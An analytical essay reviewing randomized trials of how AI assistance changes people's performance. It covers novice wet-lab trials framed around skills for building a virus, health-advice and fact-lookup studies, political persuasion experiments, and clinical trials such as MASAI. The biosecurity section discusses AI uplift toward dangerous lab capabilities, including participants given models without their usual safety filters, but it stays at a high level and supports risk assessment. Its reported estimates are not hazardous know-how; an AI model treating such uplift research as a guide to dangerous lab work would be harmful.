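Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. The work took about three days, and everyone could try twice.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favor would still occur about a quarter of the time. After two attempts, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives the total for the group without o1 as three, but its results for the separate attempts add up to two.

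When participants got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance. The control group therefore had some help beyond the internet, which could have hidden part of o1's benefit.

The pilot's more useful findings came from observation. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. This stopped when they switched to o1, but they complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers also decided that their task was too easy. They recommend one that almost nobody in the control group can complete, so that AI has room to improve the result.

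### The Active Site trial

A much larger trial had the opposite problem, because hardly anyone in either group finished. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Each worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

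*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which all participants had four hours of training in using language models before researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use AI as well. The internet-only group could use search engines, YouTube and scientific papers, and could read forums but not post on them. Software blocked chatbots and AI summaries. The other group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

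The five tasks represent skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants practiced measuring liquids, kept human cells alive (cell culture), assembled pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produced a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself, and measured genetic material. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

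Two coordinators collected the finished samples and mixed those from both groups before assessment, so the scientists judging them did not know who had used AI. The participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected how hard they tried.

#### Success at the core tasks

The preregistered main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the control group's 6.6%, that interval gives a success rate with AI of between just under 2% and about 17%. The trial makes a huge effect unlikely, but AI could still have more than doubled the success rate.

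Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, with a gap of more than 13 points. It narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), even in a one-sided test for a benefit from AI. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference. But leaving out people who dropped out can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier and in fewer attempts. AI probably helped with this task, though the size of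 the benefit is uncertain.

#### What the researchers found by pooling the tasks

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and about an 86% chance that it is above 1. The upper limit is the same as in the main result by coincidence.

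For the core sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, even though one fewer person completed it with AI than without. This is because the model also includes the AI group's better results elsewhere, which suggest that the one-person difference was mostly luck. This is a sensible use of the data, but the researchers added the analysis afterwards, so it deserves less confidence than a positive result on their registered outcome would.

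They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of cloning. As with the five tasks in OpenAI's 2024 trial, these results are not independent, especially since each step depends on earlier ones. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further is 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

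Getting further would matter to an attacker with more than eight weeks to spend, unless everyone eventually got stuck at the same late step.

#### Why AI did not help more

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. This suggests that beginners needed to see things done, since video shows what healthy cells look like better than text does. But the AI group divided its time among several models and used them more often than any single website, so the ranking doesn't show that YouTube was more helpful than all the models together. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

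A lack of manual skill seems to explain less of the poor results in cloning than it first appeared to. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials for that task, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen the right DNA, but only 12 of them (21%) finished. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination, and another 4 used the wrong method. The remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

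The 41% may overstate how easy the hands-on work was, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But choosing the DNA involves no hands-on work, and the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to current models, at least for the parts of the work that depend on correct information.

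Hong and colleagues also made the work easier for both groups than a real attempt would be, by supplying the laboratory and materials and not requiring participants to connect the tasks into a complete project. However, participants couldn't email a biologist or ask a question on a forum, as someone without AI normally could. This made the internet-only group a weaker baseline than ordinary work without AI, which may have made AI look more useful.

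### A much larger effect on written protocols

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used AI models as for people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but 4.7 is an odds ratio. Like the 4.16 that Zhang and colleagues reported, it overstates the change in probability. If 10% of the internet-only group wrote a feasible protocol, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 34% did with AI, or 3.4 times the rate. If half of the internet-only group did, the figure with AI would be about 82%, or 1.6 times the rate. AISI does not give the rates, so readers can't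 tell which example is closer.

The two studies' results look slightly more similar when both are expressed as odds ratios. In the Active Site trial, the odds ratio for cell culture is about 1.8, while the risk ratio is 1.25. The odds ratio for the core tasks is still below 1.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what participants had to produce. A language model can write nearly all of a protocol, and a novice who copies it out gets credit for the model's work. AISI describes scoring AI-written protocols on a 10-point scale, on which anything below 5 lacks an essential component, and it checked selected protocols in a laboratory. Those checks test whether the instructions can work, but not whether the novice could have followed them. In the Active Site trial, participants got no credit for a good protocol until they had used it to make the required sample.

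The internet-only group could also use the eight weeks to catch up. If their cells died, they knew something was wrong and could watch another video and try again. Someone who only writes a protocol may never find out that it is bad.

Both results could be correct even if AI helps people only with writing protocols. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the share of people with a feasible protocol from 20% to 54% (an odds ratio of 4.7), and that one in ten of those people can carry it out. The share who succeed in the laboratory then rises from 2% to 5.4%. With 76 people in each group, there would be on average about 1.5 successes without AI and 4 with it, and a trial of that size would usually fail to detect the difference. Zhang and colleagues also found that AI helped novices far more on desk-based tasks than in this laboratory trial.

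AISI has run its own laboratory studies and says they show that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to a language model. It gives no success rates and does not mention a control group. Five of Active Site's participants completed all the core tasks without AI, so a novice's success with a model doesn't show that the novice needed it. AISI adds that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between AI use and success in cell culture. Neither finding shows what would happen if people used AI more, because participants chose how much to use it.

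### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues give the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks.

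| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for beginners. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could also be partly chance. But the virologists predicted the ratio of success rates with and without AI more accurately than the superforecasters did. Their median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it.

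The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

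The estimates changed little, partly because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled to 0.7%.

The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. These figures look low if the newer models have stopped making the mistakes that held people back in 2025.

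### Why the internet-only result was useful

Forecasts for people without AI ranged from a median of 8% among superforecasters to 30% among virologists. If Active Site had tested only people with AI, readers would have interpreted the same 5.2% according to how well they expected people to do without it. Those who thought that novices could never do this work unaided would have concluded that AI gave four people a dangerous new ability, while those who agreed with the virologists would have concluded that AI made people much worse.

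Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, argues in a post for METR (2026) that measuring novices' ability without AI settled part of a long disagreement. If a later trial finds an increase of, say, 15 percentage points, people will better understand what that means for security.

Some skills also proved easier or harder for the internet-only group than expected. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet more than half of the group managed it. This supports the argument by Jia and colleagues that basic skills are a weak barrier. But cloning and virus production were much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested, so the argument does not extend to everything a novice must do.

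Researchers can use this result to choose sample sizes for future studies. Active Site chose its own on the assumption that 18.8% of the control group would complete the core tasks. With the true rate closer to 6.6%, detecting even a doubling of that rate would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as each group had.

### Whether to test novices or experts

Experts know what to ask a model and are more likely to notice a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a new model long before novices do. If regulators wait for novices to succeed with a model's help, they could learn of the risk late. Some past attackers had scientific training. The FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefense researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific degrees.

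The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one adult in a million would attempt an attack. A country with 250 million adults would have 250 such people, but its 250,000 trained biologists would include only 0.25 on average. If a novice succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and an expert once in five, experts account for nearly all of the risk (0.05 expected successes, against 0.0025 for novices). AI that doubled the experts' chance of success would add 0.05 expected successes. AI that raised the novices' chance to 1 in 1,000 would add about 0.25, making novices the larger source of risk.

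These numbers are invented, and the history of attacks gives some reason to think biologists are more likely than others to try. But the calculation shows that both sides can be right at different times. Experts matter more as long as novices almost never succeed, and trials with novices can show whether their success rate is changing.

By mid-2026, no public laboratory trial had measured how much AI helps experts, and none seems to have appeared since. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests that specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts in neighboring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the 153-person trial, Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed AI's effect on cell culture, but most participants had very little experience, so the trial can't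 test the review's suggestion.

Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, although he expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Experts also differ greatly, so a small trial could easily put the better ones in the same group. One solution is to give each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order.

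Researchers designing such a trial would also have to decide what equipment to allow. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes three experiments in which a laboratory robot, following scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini, correctly assembled DNA. An expert with a robot like this might need much less of the manual skill that Active Site's novices spent eight weeks trying to learn.

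## Trials with the public: health questions, fact-finding and persuasion

Most people who ask a chatbot about a headache or an election could have looked elsewhere for an answer. Several trials have therefore randomly assigned members of the public to a chatbot or another source and measured what they then believed or decided.

### Health questions

In the autumn of 2024, researchers led from Oxford asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

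One group used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, another used one based on Llama 3, and a third used one based on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each participant did up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

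When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of at most about 48%. The gap between models and people was much smaller for choosing what to do. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time, and people were right about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot.

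For a patient, choosing what to do usually matters more than identifying the illness, because someone who goes to the emergency department with the wrong illness in mind will still see a doctor. The trial found no significant difference in these choices, but a comparison between two groups of 600 has a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points either way, so any of the chatbots could have improved or worsened people's decisions by a few points without the trial detecting it.

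Both ways of getting advice would fail almost any fixed standard. More than half of the choices were wrong, both among chatbot users and among people who looked things up in the usual way, and people in every group tended to choose something less urgent than the doctors did. A newspaper that reported only the chatbot users' error rate would be accurate but would leave out this comparison.

#### Where the information was lost

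The table shows how often each model answered correctly on its own, and how often it mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant.

| Model | Right course of action, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The drop between the last two columns happened partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

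Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. A doctor would have asked about that, because it is a classic warning sign.

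More information was lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but participants named one in only about a third of their answers. The models suggested just over two conditions in a typical conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants named, 38.7% were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

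The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if it included one condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to match. This can't explain the results for the course of action, where everyone gave a single answer and the gap was much smaller.

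Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The models usually passed a set of medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases they scored more than 80% on questions about a condition that fewer than 20% of their users identified. When GPT-4o played the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on mostly different scenarios.

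#### What the control group had, and what has changed

The NHS website is a demanding baseline because it is free, professionally written and familiar to most people in the UK, and it tells readers which local service to use. In a country where a search leads mainly to advertisements and forums, the same chatbots might have beaten the baseline. Symptom checkers, which are apps that ask set questions, would be a much less consistent baseline. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found that the apps' accuracy in telling people where to seek care ranged from 11.5% to about 90%, so whether a chatbot did better or worse could depend on which app it was compared with.

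Search was the usual alternative at the time. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online. Of these, 98% used search engines for health information and 21% used chatbots. Of the 63 chatbot users, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had checked it elsewhere. Both rates were lower than for information from search engines or health websites. If people are less likely to act on a chatbot's advice, they avoid some harm from its mistakes but also miss some of the benefit of its good advice.

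Developers have since replaced all three models in the Oxford trial. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, argued that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do, and that OpenAI says its current models are roughly six times as likely to ask one as the earlier version. Follow-up questions should help when people leave out details, but they would help less when people receive a correct suggestion and choose another. How often a model asks them also doesn't show whether anyone made a better decision.

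In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who co-authored the trial writes that studies of newer chatbots in triage suggest the same problems remain, but doesn't name the studies. The 2026 test of ChatGPT Health used a newer product, but the researchers typed in the cases themselves, so it can't show whether patients now get more out of the conversation. The Oxford result is good evidence about the models of 2024 and a strong reason to test newer ones with real users, but it is weak evidence about how those tests would turn out.

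### Looking up facts with and without AI

Shopping questions matter less than medical ones, but researchers can know exactly when the AI is wrong about them. For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people in the United States to complete five tasks, each time comparing two SUVs for use as delivery vehicles and picking the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences but couldn't search the web or hold a conversation.

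The first four tasks involved popular vehicles that the model usually described correctly. For the last task, the researchers deliberately chose a vehicle whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong by confusing the seats-up and seats-down figures.

| | Ordinary search | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
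| Correct choices, last task | 93% | 47% |

People with the AI tool worked about twice as fast, and as far as the trial could tell, they were at least as accurate on the first four tasks. On the last task, though, all 27 people who received a wrong answer from the tool chose the wrong vehicle without asking again, while all 24 who received correct information chose the right one. Those who asked several simple questions got correct information more often than those who pasted in the whole problem.

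They didn't seem to notice the mistake, either. Both groups rated their results about equally reliable, and people with the AI tool enjoyed the experience more (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1). A company that measured only speed and satisfaction would have concluded that its product was better than search.

The researchers picked the last question to produce errors, so the 47% doesn't estimate how people do with AI search in general. Whether the AI tool leads to more correct choices overall depends on how common such questions are. At the trial's rates, it does so only if they make up less than about 6% of what people ask. Even that threshold may be too high, because the AI tool's 3-point lead on the easier tasks could be due to chance. Without that lead, even a few such questions would put the AI tool behind.

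A second experiment with 120 people tested a remedy. Everyone used an AI tool, this time based on GPT-3, and for some the tool highlighted in red any measurement to which the model had assigned a low probability. On the error-prone task, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked high-confidence figures in green. Many of the people shown red highlighting asked a further question. The method works only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong, and Spatharioti and colleagues set up the task so that this was usually the case.

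People may check chatbots just as rarely outside the laboratory. For *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people kept diaries of how they looked for information. ChatGPT users recorded checking an answer's accuracy only seven times, while people assigned to Google wrote about judging the credibility of their sources and choosing different sources for different needs.

### Political knowledge

Chatbots did better in a set of trials by AISI in which people asked their own questions. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) began with a survey of 2,499 people after the UK general election of July 2024. About a third of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had recently asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

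In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine without AI features, and rated the statements again. The two topics they did not research showed how much ratings changed just because people answered twice.

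Doing research with either tool made people slightly better informed. On a seven-point scale, agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points among chatbot users and 0.08 among search users, while agreement with false statements fell by 0.18 and 0.10, respectively. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

The title's claim that chatbots are "as effective" as search is slightly stronger than the data support. The researchers estimated the effect of research at 0.26 and the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02, with a 95% credible interval from −0.09 to 0.13. They had decided in advance to treat differences smaller than 0.05 as negligible. Luettgau and colleagues count the fact that the interval contains this whole negligible range as evidence of equality, but an equivalence test requires the interval to lie inside the range. Their results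 are consistent with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The results do make it unlikely that these chatbots left people misinformed on average, the fear that prompted the study.

After using a chatbot, people agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. People who used a search engine shifted in the same direction by about the same amount, so most of the shift probably came from the material available on these topics or from the choice of statements. Without the search group as a control, the results would have looked like evidence that chatbots push their users to the left.

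*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, AISI's summary for general readers, concludes that worries about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". It also notes that the evidence is limited to one country, one election and short sessions with a few models. Those models could not search the web, though newer ones usually can, and the control group did not see the AI summaries that most search engines now add.

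The vehicle experiment and the political trials conflict less than they seem to. AISI measured the average effect of whatever people chose to ask, and that average can be fine even if a few questions get confident but wrong answers that nearly everyone believes. A voter who asks when a polling station closes is in much the same position as a participant facing the last pair of SUVs. One wrong answer could make the voter miss the chance to vote, even if answers to many other questions are good on average.

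### Error rates without a comparison

Audits are better than trials at finding such mistakes. An auditor puts a list of questions to several chatbots, and experts mark the answers. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". That figure is more alarming if people would otherwise have read the NHS website than if they would have asked in a Facebook group.

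States United's *AI and Elections*, an audit of answers to American voters' questions, found that accuracy had improved and that there were no errors on some questions. But even accurate answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4% of its responses, and Google's AI in 55.6%. An election official could reasonably ask for 100%, because adding a link is easy. To tell whether voters are worse off than before, the official would also need to know how often people who use an ordinary search engine reach the official site.

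A search engine returns a page of links, some right and some wrong, so its error rate depends on which of them a person opens and believes. An auditor therefore cannot compare it directly with a chatbot's. Marking only the top result for each question would be unfair to people who compare several. News articles are easier to mark, but journalists choose their subjects, while a chatbot has to answer whatever anyone asks. The fairest design would have people look up the same questions with each source, then have experts mark the written answers without knowing which source each person had used.

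*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, an audit by Jaidka and Furniturewala, compared the news that ChatGPT-4o returned with search results from Google News and Bing. ChatGPT-4o's results were less relevant than those from Google News, but Google News had more partisan bias. An audit of ChatGPT alone could have reported the relevance and bias of its results, but not that switching to Google News would improve relevance and worsen bias.

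### Persuasion

People usually want the information they look up, but in persuasion somebody else decides what they should believe, and a chatbot could try to persuade millions of people at once. The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. It involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 conversations (University of Oxford, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, 2025). The researchers tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues (AISI, *How do AI models persuade?*).

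With so many people, even slight effects become statistically significant. Two groups of 20,000 are enough to detect a difference of about 1 percentage point in the share who agree with a policy. Statistical significance is therefore little help in judging whether an effect is large enough to worry about. That judgment depends on what the chatbot is compared with.

The table shows an invented campaign for a new tax. It gives the share of people who support the tax after each kind of contact, and what the contact costs.

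| Contact | Support the tax | Cost per person | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 40% | – | – |
| Written message | 45% | $0.50 | $10 |
| Chatbot conversation | 48% | $2 | $25 |
| Conversation with a canvasser | 49% | $30 | $333 |

The chatbot persuades 8 more people in every 100 than no message does. A leaflet would have persuaded 5 of those 8, so the chatbot adds only 3 points over the leaflet, and it is slightly less persuasive than the canvasser. Its effect sounds like a serious threat to an election when it is compared only with no message.

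The comparison changes again when cost is included. With $10,000, the campaign could persuade about 30 people through canvassers, 400 through chatbots or 1,000 through leaflets. The chatbot is less persuasive than the canvasser in each conversation, but it persuades about 13 times as many people for the same money. If the campaign has already sent a leaflet to everyone it can reach, the chatbot may be the cheapest way to win more support.

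The cost of a chatbot conversation in the table also assumes that people are willing to have one. Participants in experiments have agreed to take part and are usually paid. If a campaign had to spend $10 on advertising to find each person willing to argue with a chatbot about tax, the cost per person persuaded would rise from $25 to $150. Experiments measure what happens once a conversation starts, but they are a poor guide to how many people would start one, and that number may limit the harm more than the model's skill does. Finding willing people would be less of a problem for a company whose chatbot millions of people already use every day.

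To test whether a chatbot can change minds at all, a trial should compare it with no message. An election regulator worried about what AI adds to political campaigning should compare the chatbot with what campaigns would do with the same money. When the comparison is a written message, a language model may have written it. If so, both sides of the comparison involve AI, and the trial measures what conversation adds to text.

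#### A trial that compared chatbots with chatbots

AISI's work on political knowledge included a separate trial with 1,711 people. Some used GPT-4o instructed either to persuade them or to support what they already believed, while the comparison group used GPT-4o without such instructions. Luettgau and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how much people's belief in true and false statements changed.

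This is reassuring about misinformation, but weak evidence that the chatbot failed to persuade. The researchers randomly chose which side the persuasive chatbot would take. If it moved half its users toward a claim and the other half away from it, the two effects could cancel out in the average. The published analysis does not separate them. A campaign would push everyone in the same direction. AISI also cites other research it has done that suggests models are becoming more persuasive.

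#### What random assignment does not settle

Unlike a written message, which is the same for everyone who receives it, a conversation depends partly on the person having it. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist might calm the conversation down, while the troll might make it worse. Random assignment shows the average effect of giving people that chatbot, but not the effect of a rude conversation, because the two participants may have different conversations.

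This limits what researchers can learn from transcripts. Suppose people whose conversations contained more facts changed their minds more often. The facts may have persuaded them, or open-minded people may have both asked for more facts and been easier to persuade. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot instructed to use many facts or one instructed to use few. Even then, the trial would measure the effect of the instructions rather than of the facts themselves, since some people would still get their chatbot to give more facts than others received.

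## Trials in health care: clinicians, standard care and waiting lists

The symptoms in the Oxford trial were invented, so the chatbots' advice could not affect anyone's health. Other trials have tested AI in the care of real patients, against baselines ranging from two specialists to no treatment.

### Breast screening with two radiologists as the baseline

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this double reading with AI-supported reading in about 106,000 women, who joined in 2021 and 2022. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

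*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, summarizes the trial's earlier results. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Among the first 80,000 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the radiologists did not find more cancers just by raising more alarms.

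A screening program can find more cancers overall and still miss more of the fast-growing ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so AI would pass if the data ruled out a ratio of 1.2 or more. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. AI passed because the upper limit of the confidence interval, 1.18, was just below 1.2.

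The Lancet trial of AI mammography did not establish a reduction in interval cancers, although AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports one. The observed difference was about 11 cancers between two groups of 53,000 women, and the data are also consistent with an 18% increase. But the trial is good evidence that AI can save nearly half of the reading work without missing many more dangerous cancers, which is enough for a health service that is short of radiologists.

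The benefit of finding the extra cancers at screening is less clear. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but the interval cancer rate was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been detected before the next screening. Early detection is useful for those that would have kept growing, but others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured either this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

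The reduction in work also depends on the Swedish baseline, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one does, so there is no second reading to drop. A hospital there would have to justify the AI by the cancers it finds, and that part of the result is less certain.

The software had also changed by the time the final result came out in 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on older mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

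### Doctors with their usual resources

A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues tested a broader task than finding a tumor in an image. Doctors diagnosed written cases, either with their usual resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The control group could look things up, unlike the doctors Microsoft compared with MAI-DxO. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez.

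A hospital that knew only GPT-4's score when working alone might have expected it to add 18 points, but it added about 2. Many doctors, like the novices in the biosecurity trials, must have had a better answer available than the one they gave.

But telling doctors to trust the model more would be a risky remedy. Sánchez describes another trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors even though they had trained in AI literacy. Doctors need to follow good advice and reject bad advice, and their average score with a mostly accurate model is a poor test of whether they can reject bad advice.

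In a second trial by the same group, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, GPT-4 did improve doctors' performance on decisions about patient care. The 2024 result therefore doesn't rule out that language models can help doctors. Neither trial could show whether patients would have done better.

### Clinics with few doctors

In Kenya, clinical officers provide much of the primary care. They train for three years and complete a one-year internship. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, developed a tool called AI Consult to check their work during each visit. It sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians still make every decision themselves and can ignore a yellow signal, but they must read and acknowledge a red one before they continue.

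*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40,000 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians would get the tool, and the study included 57 with it and 49 without. 108 physicians, including 29 from Kenya, then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the reductions in errors after the first month of use and the approximate error rates they imply.

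| Part of the visit | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The tool prevented a treatment error in about 1 visit in 14, a substantial benefit for software that checks every visit. However, the physicians still found errors in about half of the treatment plans written with its help.

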